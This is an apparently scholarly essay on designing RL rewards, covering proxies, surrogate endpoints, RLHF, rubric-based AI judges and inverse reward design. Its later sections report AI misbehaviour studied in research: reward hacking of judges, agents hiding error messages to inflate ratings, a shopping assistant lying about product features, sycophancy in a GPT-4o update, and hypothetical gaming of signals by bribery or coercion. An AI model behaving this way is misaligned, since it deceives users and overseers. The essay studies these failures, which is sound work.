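A car's log doesn't record fear, but it may record things that go along with fear. A frightened passenger grips the door handle, looks up from her newspaper, rates the ride badly or books with another company next time, and the company can record all of these. Rides that differ in something people care about rarely match in every possible reading. The readings in the proof may therefore be identical only because the company hasn't measured enough.

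A proxy with a stable link to the outcome doesn't have to be right about every ride, because its errors cancel in the average. On this view, an unmeasured outcome usually means the designer has more work to do, and designers lack a good method for doing it.

### From a task description to variables

Shi and Knox offer such a method for people with no expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer lists every objective she can think of for the task and asks why each one matters. The answer may reveal a deeper objective, so she asks again, and stops when the remaining objectives account for everything on the original list. In their driving example, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time. Avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes matter because they save money. Driving safely and smoothly matters because it reduces collisions and passenger discomfort.

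This step already prevents some mistakes. For example, rewarding a car for saving time stops it from driving ten minutes out of its way to avoid roadworks that would have delayed it by one minute, which it could do if it were rewarded for avoiding construction.

The designer then finds measurable variables for each fundamental objective. Shi and Knox use trip duration in seconds for time and dollars for cost, which are nearly the same as the objectives. For collisions they use peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These are looser proxies, since hitting a wall stops a car abruptly but clipping a cyclist barely slows it. For passenger discomfort they use a passenger satisfaction score.

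No instrument in the car produces a satisfaction score. Someone has to obtain it, perhaps from a survey, with the biases that Knox and colleagues warned about, or from a model that estimates the passenger's state. Satisfaction is hard to measure for the same reasons as comfort, and the rest of the procedure takes the score as given.

Shi and Knox foresee three problems with proxies and suggest a remedy for each. If an objective has no proxy, they advise breaking it into more concrete parts that do. If the system can't observe the proxy during training, they advise replacing it with variables further up the causal chain. If the system could game the proxy, they advise using several, chosen so that gaming them all at once would require behavior that nearly meets the objective.

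Breaking an objective into parts can make some of the parts measurable. A passenger's comfort might consist of gentle braking, a pleasant temperature, quiet, and confidence that the car has detected the hazard ahead. Sensors can measure braking, temperature and noise, but not the passenger's confidence, which is why comfort was hard to measure in the first place.

The advice to use several proxies works less well with the reward that Shi and Knox build, which is a weighted sum, because a system can do well on a sum without gaming every proxy. Suppose the company scores comfort by smoothness, ratings and repeat bookings, each out of 10 and equally weighted. Considerate driving earns 7 on each, for a total of 21. A service that brakes late but makes its rival hard to find in the app earns 6 for smoothness, 6 for ratings and 10 for bookings, for a total of 22, so training favors it. If the reward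 were the lowest of the three scores, considerate driving would win by 7 to 6. The method allows a designer to do this, because the variables in the sum may themselves be nonlinear, but she has to think of it herself.

### Choosing a cheap set of variables

The search for variables usually produces more than a reward function needs, and some are expensive. Shi and Knox therefore draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The task is to find the cheapest selection that covers every variable the designer cares about.

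Suppose satisfaction depends on peak deceleration and trip duration. A survey costs 10 units per ride, and every other reading costs 1. The company can drop the survey and record both causes instead, for 2 units. The best choice is less obvious in larger graphs, but Shi and Knox prove that a selection works exactly when it blocks every path along the arrows from a variable without causes to a variable the designer cares about. Finding the cheapest such selection is equivalent to finding the cheapest way to cut a network of pipes so that no water gets through, which standard algorithms can do quickly. A designer who doesn't know all the costs or arrows can start from a selection she likes and swap expensive variables for cheaper causes until it fits her budget.

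The result depends on the graph being correct, and Shi and Knox assume that someone can determine the causal relationships. In the example, satisfaction also depends on how early the car starts to brake. If the graph omits this dependence, the algorithm's output will still indicate that deceleration and duration cover satisfaction. The company will then drop the survey, the only measurement that could have revealed the mistake, and a car that brakes late but just under the limit will score well.

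A missing arrow is this harmful only if it starts from something the system can change. A passenger's mood also depends on whether she slept well the night before, but the car's driving can't affect that. Leaving sleep out makes the prediction noisier but doesn't change how the policies rank.

### Fitting the weights

The reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a selected variable and each w its weight. To find the weights, the designer asks people which of two invented rides they would rather take. Suppose the only unknown is how many extra minutes a passenger would accept for one more point of satisfaction, and the answer lies between 0 and 16. Asking whether she would prefer a 20-minute ride with a score of 3 or a 28-minute ride with a score of 4 splits that range in half. Four such questions narrow it to one minute. Dividing the possible weights is harder with more variables,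 but existing methods still eliminate a guaranteed share of them with each answer. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and only with the logarithm of the precision.

Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because the procedure leaves out any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. But this also hides mistakes. Suppose the passenger's true figure is 10 minutes, but she answers the first question carelessly and chooses the shorter ride, so the range becomes 0 to 8 minutes. She then correctly answers that she would accept 4, 6 and 7 minutes, and the procedure ends with a range of 7 to 8 minutes and no sign of the mistake. Occasionally repeating a question would help catch such mistakes and add little work.

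Shi and Knox report no experiments, but *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a related method. One language model plays the stakeholder and another a facilitator. They agree on a small set of variables and write a short program to compute each one. The method then draws imagined runs at random from plausible ranges, collects preferences between pairs that differ in at most two variables, and fits the weights. The researchers tried it on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. The learned reward's ranking of 500 runs agreed more closely with a reference reward's ranking than when a language model wrote the reward function directly. The method also matched or beat alternatives that used real runs for the comparisons.

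This is good evidence that such a procedure can choose among available readings and weight them sensibly, but it is not evidence about unmeasured outcomes. The reference reward was a function of the recorded situations and actions, and the preferences came from that reward or from a language model, not from people living under a lockdown. The two language models also discuss which objectives the available observations can measure, so an objective without a reading drops out before preferences are collected.

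### Putting a price on every outcome

Knox and colleagues suggest that a designer could avoid fitting weights by expressing every outcome in money and adding up the amounts. The return of a ride would then be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone affected. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay. Systems for stock trading and tax collection already learn from rewards in currency, though Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that did.

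Putting a monetary value on outcomes is particularly useful when they are too rare to learn from. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a maneuver that adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone has an expected cost of $1.16. The designer needs an estimate of that risk but doesn't need a death in the training data, and can therefore price a measurable precursor, such as a near miss, based on the outcome it predicts.

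The estimate also has to be accurate. Suppose passengers would pay $3 to avoid a frightening ride, and the company predicts fear from smoothness. In the earlier example, the company would have predicted from its records that 13% of rides would be frightening after training, but the real figure was 51%. The reward would deduct an average of $0.39 per ride for fear when it should deduct $1.53. Prices also depend on how much money people have. A poor resident may be able to offer less for a quiet night than a rich passenger would offer to arrive a minute sooner, and a reward that adds up what each would pay will then favor the faster, noisier ride.

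### Rewards grounded in many signals

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that a system could choose among hundreds of signals and revise its choice as it learns, instead of relying on a handful of variables that a designer picks in advance. Silver and Sutton object that companies train language models on the judgments of experts who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system that learns from such judgments can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would rather use grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the system has acted, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material.

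People can supply grounded signals too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Likewise, a passenger's report after a ride would count as grounded, unlike an engineer's opinion of a planned route.

To turn such signals into a reward, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the system's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system pursues the current mixture of signals, while the user's later reports of how satisfied she is adjust the network and gradually change the mixture. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other when they notice someone gaming those targets. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment."

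This proposal is stronger than a fixed proxy because it includes a way to detect when a link has weakened. If smooth rides became frightening, passengers would report lower satisfaction and the network could give smoothness less weight. This works if passengers' reports reflect their fear and arrive before much harm is done. It does not help with the town's bus route, because the passengers who rate the rides have no reason to mention it.

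Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning systems, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the proposal fails because a sufficiently capable system could game any of these signals. It could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, bribe an examiner to improve an exam result, or coerce the user into giving good feedback. He thinks adjusting the mixture of signals wouldn't help, because every reward in the hundred-dimensional range of options would still be dangerous. Byrnes accepts that programmers can currently spot such behavior and correct the reward, but he expects this to stop working once systems can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

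Byrnes's examples show that a signal can be reliable for one system and worthless for another. A car that controls only its steering, throttle and brakes can't bribe anyone, so a passenger's rating may be a fair proxy for comfort. An assistant with access to the passenger's phone and bank account has many more ways to raise the same rating. Byrnes is less convincing when he moves from single signals to every possible mixture of them. If the reward requires good results from a tracker, a heart monitor and the user's own report, it is harder to game than the tracker alone. But Silver and Sutton don't specify a mixture that requires all its signals to be good, and a system might still find a way to game one that did.

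In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that if a reward depends only on visible behavior, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. This applies to weaker systems as well. The penalty treats an undetected lie the same as an honest answer, so the lie earns more reward overall if it has any advantage in another signal.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

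Medicine has long experience of proxies that seemed safe. A trial that waits to see who dies may take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumor size, which they call a surrogate endpoint. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome that matters. The central condition is

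P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's prediction of the outcome. This is the stable link, with treatments in place of policies. The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate.

When it fails, a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients, even though patients with better readings do better. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose that half of untreated patients have a regular heartbeat, and that 2% of those with a regular heartbeat die, against 6% of the rest. The overall death rate is 4%. A drug gives 90% of patients a regular heartbeat, but it is also slightly toxic and adds three percentage points to everyone's risk. The death rate is then

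0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 9% = 4.5% + 0.9% = 5.4%

Patients with a regular heartbeat are more likely to survive, whether or not they take the drug. The drug makes a regular heartbeat more common, yet more patients die with it than without it. The smooth rides in the earlier example followed the same pattern.

A well-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. Researchers first gave patients a drug to check that it suppressed their irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned those who responded to either continue with the drug or take a placebo. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Because the drugs had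 already improved the proxy in these patients, a failure to suppress irregular heartbeats can't explain the extra deaths.

The trial also shows why Prentice's criterion is hard to apply. To check it for a new drug, researchers need data on the outcome itself, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Evidence from older drugs helps only if the new one works in a similar way. A reward designer faces a similar problem each time training produces a new policy.

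### Rewarding a cause in place of its effect

When a proxy can't be observed in training, Shi and Knox advise substituting variables that causally affect it. This advice is in tension with a rule that Knox and colleagues take from the standard textbooks: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They judged that 13 of 19 published driving systems broke this rule by rewarding heuristics such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes. In one racing game, the cars took worse lines around the track because they were rewarded for staying in the middle of it.

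Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such heuristics, which reward things people do on the way to a good result, can reduce performance by as much as the environment allows. Their example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. There it can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

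Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A system that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the two goals, so its average reward per step is

(100 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.97

This is the best it can do. Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, because it leads to something good, and leaves the other rewards correct. Under this proxy, moving on earns (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

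The general result concerns proxies that mix up reward and value. The value V of a state is, roughly, how much more reward than usual the best policy can expect to collect from that state onward. Apart from scale and a constant, the proxy is

(1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward and β is the degree of confusion. With the numbers above, the instrumental goal's value exceeds the common state's by about 97, nearly as much as the terminal goal's does, because the large reward is only one step away. A β of 0.03 is then enough to cause the failure: the proxy pays about 1.9 per step for staying and about 1.0 for moving on. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make every policy that maximizes the proxy earn −1.

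The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that their definition of confusion is too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the states with high reward are hard to revisit, and the system can make frequent visits to states with high value but poor reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung and stayed there because it received reward for being close to success. By contrast, Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a chess player knows exactly which results are ends and can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to everything else, including keeping the queen.

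The three-state example also shows that the causal graph omits a cause of the terminal goal, the system's decision to move on from the instrumental goal. Training can change that decision. Someone who watched only the best policy could miss this cause, because under that policy every visit to the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal. An upstream variable is a safe substitute when the outcome follows from it whatever the system does next. The force of an impact is a reasonable substitute for injuries that appear a day later, because nothing the car does afterward will change them much. Signaling early is a worse substitute for calm, since the car can signal early and then brake late.

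Known methods can reward intermediate steps without this danger. The designer can give each state a score for progress, then reward the system for increases in the score and penalize it for decreases. A system that stays put or goes around in a circle gains nothing overall. Knox and colleagues recommend methods of this kind because they guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the best policies are the same with and without the added reward. These methods help a system learn faster from a reward that is already right, but if the rest of the reward contains no information about calm, an addition that leaves the best policies unchanged can't make them any calmer.

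### When a proxy is enough

A proxy is good enough when its link to the outcome stays at least roughly stable across the policies that training might produce. A designer can support that claim by explaining how the proxy and the outcome are connected and checking whether the system's actions can affect one without the other. For example, a passenger's comfort in a hot car depends on the cabin temperature, and the car can't easily improve the thermometer reading without also cooling her if the thermometer is near her and not beside the air vent. Smoothness doesn't have such a stable link to calm, because a car can brake late but smoothly and still alarm the passenger.

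The designer can also test the link if she can measure the outcome on some rides, even if measuring it on all of them would be too expensive. In the smooth-ride example, the trained car does better than the old drivers as long as more than about 68% of its smooth rides are calm. The company could interview passengers after 400 randomly chosen smooth rides. If 75% of those rides had been calm, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, the company could be fairly confident that training had helped. If 50% had been calm, it would know to stop. The company would have to keep the interviews out of the reward so that training does not push the car to influence the answers. It would also have to repeat the interviews whenever the policy changes substantially.

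Such a test depends on passengers being willing and able to say how they felt, and it doesn't help with outcomes that happen years later, such as the town losing its bus route.

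## Second view: let human or model judges supply what instruments miss

The company interviews passengers to test its smoothness proxy but keeps their answers out of the reward. Other researchers would base training on such answers. A passenger who can't define a good ride can usually tell which of two rides was better, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the approach to this observation. Comparing is also easier than scoring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that people can reliably pick the better of two paragraphs of text, even though nobody can give a paragraph a meaningful number.

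Asking a passenger to compare rides offers a way around the proof that no function of the instrument readings can separate two rides with identical readings. The passenger is in effect one more instrument, and her answer can differ between the calm ride and the frightening one even when the logs are identical. She also weighs everything that matters to her without the designer having to list it. Her comparisons can therefore reflect outcomes that no sensor registers, including some that nobody has managed to define.

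### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to train on such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into two steps: fitting a reward model to people's preferences, and using that model to make preferred outputs more likely. Companies mostly apply it to language models. A user's question x goes to the language model, which writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network r that gives each answer a number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula linking those numbers to people's choices:

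P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer ahead by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one ahead by 3 points has a 95% chance. The fitting algorithm adjusts the network to make the choices people made as likely as possible. If people chose one answer over another 80 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points. Because the network scores the text of an answer, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

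Training then resembles the loop for the driverless car. The language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A designer can collect all the comparisons before training or keep collecting them as the language model changes. Collecting them throughout training costs more, but it shows how people judge the new kinds of answer the model produces.

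The formula works poorly when outcomes differ enormously in value. Almost everyone prefers a safe ride to a crash, and a gap of 10 points predicts 99.995% agreement. In the earlier calculation, a company that tolerates one crash in 10,000 rides needed a gap of 100,000. No realistic number of comparisons between safe rides and crashes could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100,000. The designer would have to ask about gambles, such as whether people would rather stay at home or take a ride with one chance in 10,000 of a crash.

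Comparisons also help less when the reward model has less information than the judge. Both have the full text of a written answer, but a reward model that scores rides from the car's log can't distinguish rides with identical logs. A passenger's comparisons can still help the reward model learn which patterns in the log tend to go with fear, such as braking late and just under the limit. But the resulting score is another proxy, which is useful only if its relationship to calm remains stable. To use passengers' judgments directly, the company would have to keep asking for them throughout training.

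Direct judgments are useful only if they are reliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most of their methodology sections give no statistic on how often the judges agreed.

### Rubrics and AI judges

A computer can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run tests on a program. It can't check medical advice this way, because an answer can be correct but leave something out, or can be dangerous even though it covers everything. A rubric lists in writing what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge, which is a language model, decides whether an answer contains it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics being used where no checkable answer exists. It also describes their use alongside checkable answers, for instance to penalize faulty reasoning that reached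 the right result.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics as the main reward in medicine and science. One of their questions concerns a man with severely acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven items. Using the formula and recommending the safe dose are essential, three others are important, one is optional, and one guards against a common error. In one version of the method, the reward is

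(sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding errors. The weights for this question add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every item except the safe dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, which is a high mark for advice that could harm the patient. In another version, the AI judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall.

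The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on about 20,000 questions in each field. Larger models had written the rubrics from reference answers. The small model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a method in which the judge scored answers without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%.

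In a separate comparison, a model trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions scored 23.9% on 1,000 others when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer, 35.9% with rubrics a model wrote from one, and 34.8% with rubrics people wrote. Most of the gain over the 23.9% baseline therefore doesn't require a person to write each rubric, though expert information still helps.

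GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench tests, so some of the gain there may reflect the judge's mistakes. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include favoring answers that are long, agree with the user or assert their own quality. Training can raise the score through any of these biases without improving the answer.

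### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge with no such bias can still be wrong about the facts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so the judges approved and the wrong behavior was rewarded.

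Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does in such cases. A judge sees an observation o(τ) of the trajectory τ, forms a belief B about which trajectories could have produced it, and rates what she sees by the average return she expects:

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o(τ)) · G(τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′

Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen everything. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, enough comparisons lead the reward model to G_obs instead of the true return G. Training then favors the policy that looks best to her. For any policy,

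apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two ways the policy that looks best to a judge can be worse than the best policy. Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better because it increases the judge's overestimation. Overjustification occurs when a policy reduces the judge's underestimation but lowers the true value. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if he spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done and leaves no time to plan the next week. Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks best to the judge, at least one of these failures must occur. This follows from the equation, since a policy can look better while being worse only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

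Their example is an AI agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point to the user, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that runs programs on the graphics chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes having errors hidden. The judge reads only the log. If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The judge's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure.

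| Policy | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. But hiding the errors, which is called deceptive inflation, looks better to the judge, because the judge half believes that the log of a failed installation came from an agent that sensibly stopped. When success is unlikely and the judge is very suspicious, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the judge suspects that a short log hides errors. Training then leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts a CUDA installation that will probably fail, simply because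 the log will prove that it hid nothing.

Making the judge more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In the 50% case, training selects the right policy if the judge's suspicion is above five in six. But if the chance of success is above zero and below one in three, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy.

### When the true ranking can be recovered

If the judge knew exactly which policy the system was following and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, her average rating of that policy would be correct, because her belief after each observation would match how often each trajectory produced it. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since training keeps changing the policy and nobody can tell the judge precisely what it has become.

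A more promising route is to accept her mistaken beliefs and correct for them. Suppose the designer knows what the judge believes after every possible observation. Her choices then reveal the average return she expects after each one, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return, again up to a constant, exactly when no other change to the step rewards would leave all her choices the same. In symbols, the condition is

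ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

where **Γ** turns step rewards into returns, **B** turns returns into the judge's expectations, im **Γ** is the set of returns that step rewards can produce, and ker **B** is the set of returns that average to zero under her beliefs after every observation.

The CUDA example fails this condition because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely. Adding 100 points to success with suppression and subtracting 100 from success without it would then leave all her choices the same, so they can't rule out the altered reward. A system trained on that reward would always suppress error messages.

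The condition holds in a similar example, where the judge may underestimate an agent that installs a package silently. The step rewards also appear in trajectories that the judge can identify, and those trajectories determine the value of the ambiguous ones. In four small simulations across both examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the true return was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the designer's model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

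Because no designer could list a person's beliefs about every possible trajectory, Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it moved quickly. Suppose a judge gives 5 points to a clip in which she thinks the hand did both, and 2 points to one in which she thinks it only moved quickly. Grasping is then worth 3 points to her, even if the hand in the first clip never touched the ball. If she believed that every clip showed both, a designer could learn only their combined value of 5 points. In general, her beliefs must vary enough across the clips to determine the value of every combination of features that can occur.

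This recovers what the judge values, but rewarding an outcome also requires detecting when it happens. A simulator records the ball's position, so the designer can reward a real grasp. The ride company could learn in the same way exactly how much passengers value calm and still have no measurement of their calm on a particular ride.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

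Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

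OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its trial with users didn't measure it in enough detail. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' reports and released the update.

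By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It withdrew the update because of the sycophancy, which it thought could harm users' mental health and encourage emotional dependence and risky behavior. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

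The trial with users shared a weakness with the new reward. It relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a response that pleased people in the moment could do well in both training and testing. Anyone who looked for the flattery could see it, and the expert testers had come close to identifying it. But users could not tell when they clicked whether the advice would serve them well a month later. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so its accounts are evidence that user approval contributed to the problem, but they don't show by how much.

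### Better judges

One response to these failures is to use more capable judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With the weaker judge, the share of these items that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

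The weaker judge tended to credit answers that met only half of a requirement or were merely on the right topic. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with this judge reached its best score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

A better judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes attempts to limit such damage, including randomly dropping some rubric items during training and fixing faults in the rubric beforehand. Both depend on a person or model that can recognize what a good answer requires.

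### Later judgments

People can also judge better once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and has to ask the assistant which products have it. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

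In training, a language model played both the customer and the judge. When it rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when none of the products did. In the alternative method, another simulation first showed the judge what the customer had bought, and satisfaction and true value rose together. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be perfectly accurate. As long as they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

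Two hundred people then used the two assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on later feedback. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. With the first assistant, the average value of the purchases was −0.16 and the regret rate was 64%, compared with 0.43 and 23% with the second. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgment matters, although the purchases were hypothetical and buyers could learn whether the product met their needs as soon as they had decided. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

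### AI help for judges

An AI system could help a judge by pointing out things she would otherwise miss. Gunjal and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other deliberately altered. Rubrics written by a language model helped judges of every size choose the approved answer more often. Small judges gained the most, and the rubrics helped more when the model writing them had a reference answer. So written guidance can improve a judgment, but these judges were AI models, and the altered answers did not come from a model trained against them.

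Lang and colleagues suggest letting human judges question the system about behavior they couldn't observe. This would help only if its answers were truthful, and they note that getting a model to report the information it has is an unsolved problem. Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model to represent what a judge believes, so that training can correct for her mistakes. Their proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiment. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. A helper rewarded for persuading the judge could learn to mislead her in the same way.

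All these methods depend on someone being able to find out what happened while there is still time to act on it. A passenger knows that she was frightened, and an engineer with the full log can discover a hidden error. But passengers could compare a million pairs of rides without revealing that the town will lose its bus route in three years. The company could simulate the town's future and show the result to its judges, as Liang and colleagues did with purchases. The cars would then gain nothing by impressing passengers, but the judges would be rating a forecast. If the simulation wrongly predicted that people would keep taking the bus, every judge would approve of the cheap rides, and the company would not discover the mistake until bus ridership had fallen.

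## Third view: keep the incomplete reward but limit how it is pursued

On the third view, the company should keep an incomplete reward but treat it as partial information about what people want, and limit how strongly its cars pursue it. The company can do this even if no proxy or judge reveals in time that a town will lose its bus route. In the earlier example with two attributes, rewarding speed alone helped while the service was slow but did harm once it was fast enough.

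An ordinary learning algorithm gives zero weight to any outcome missing from the reward, whether nobody cares about it, the designer didn't think of it, or she couldn't measure it. The methods below are meant to keep the algorithm from ignoring outcomes that matter, and each requires someone to know something about what the reward leaves out.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed in 2017, takes the written reward as a clue to the true one. The system applies Bayes' rule:

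P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training setting) × P(true reward)

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behavior she values in the setting where she trains the system. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what she values in situations that came up in training, but weak evidence of what she values in other situations.

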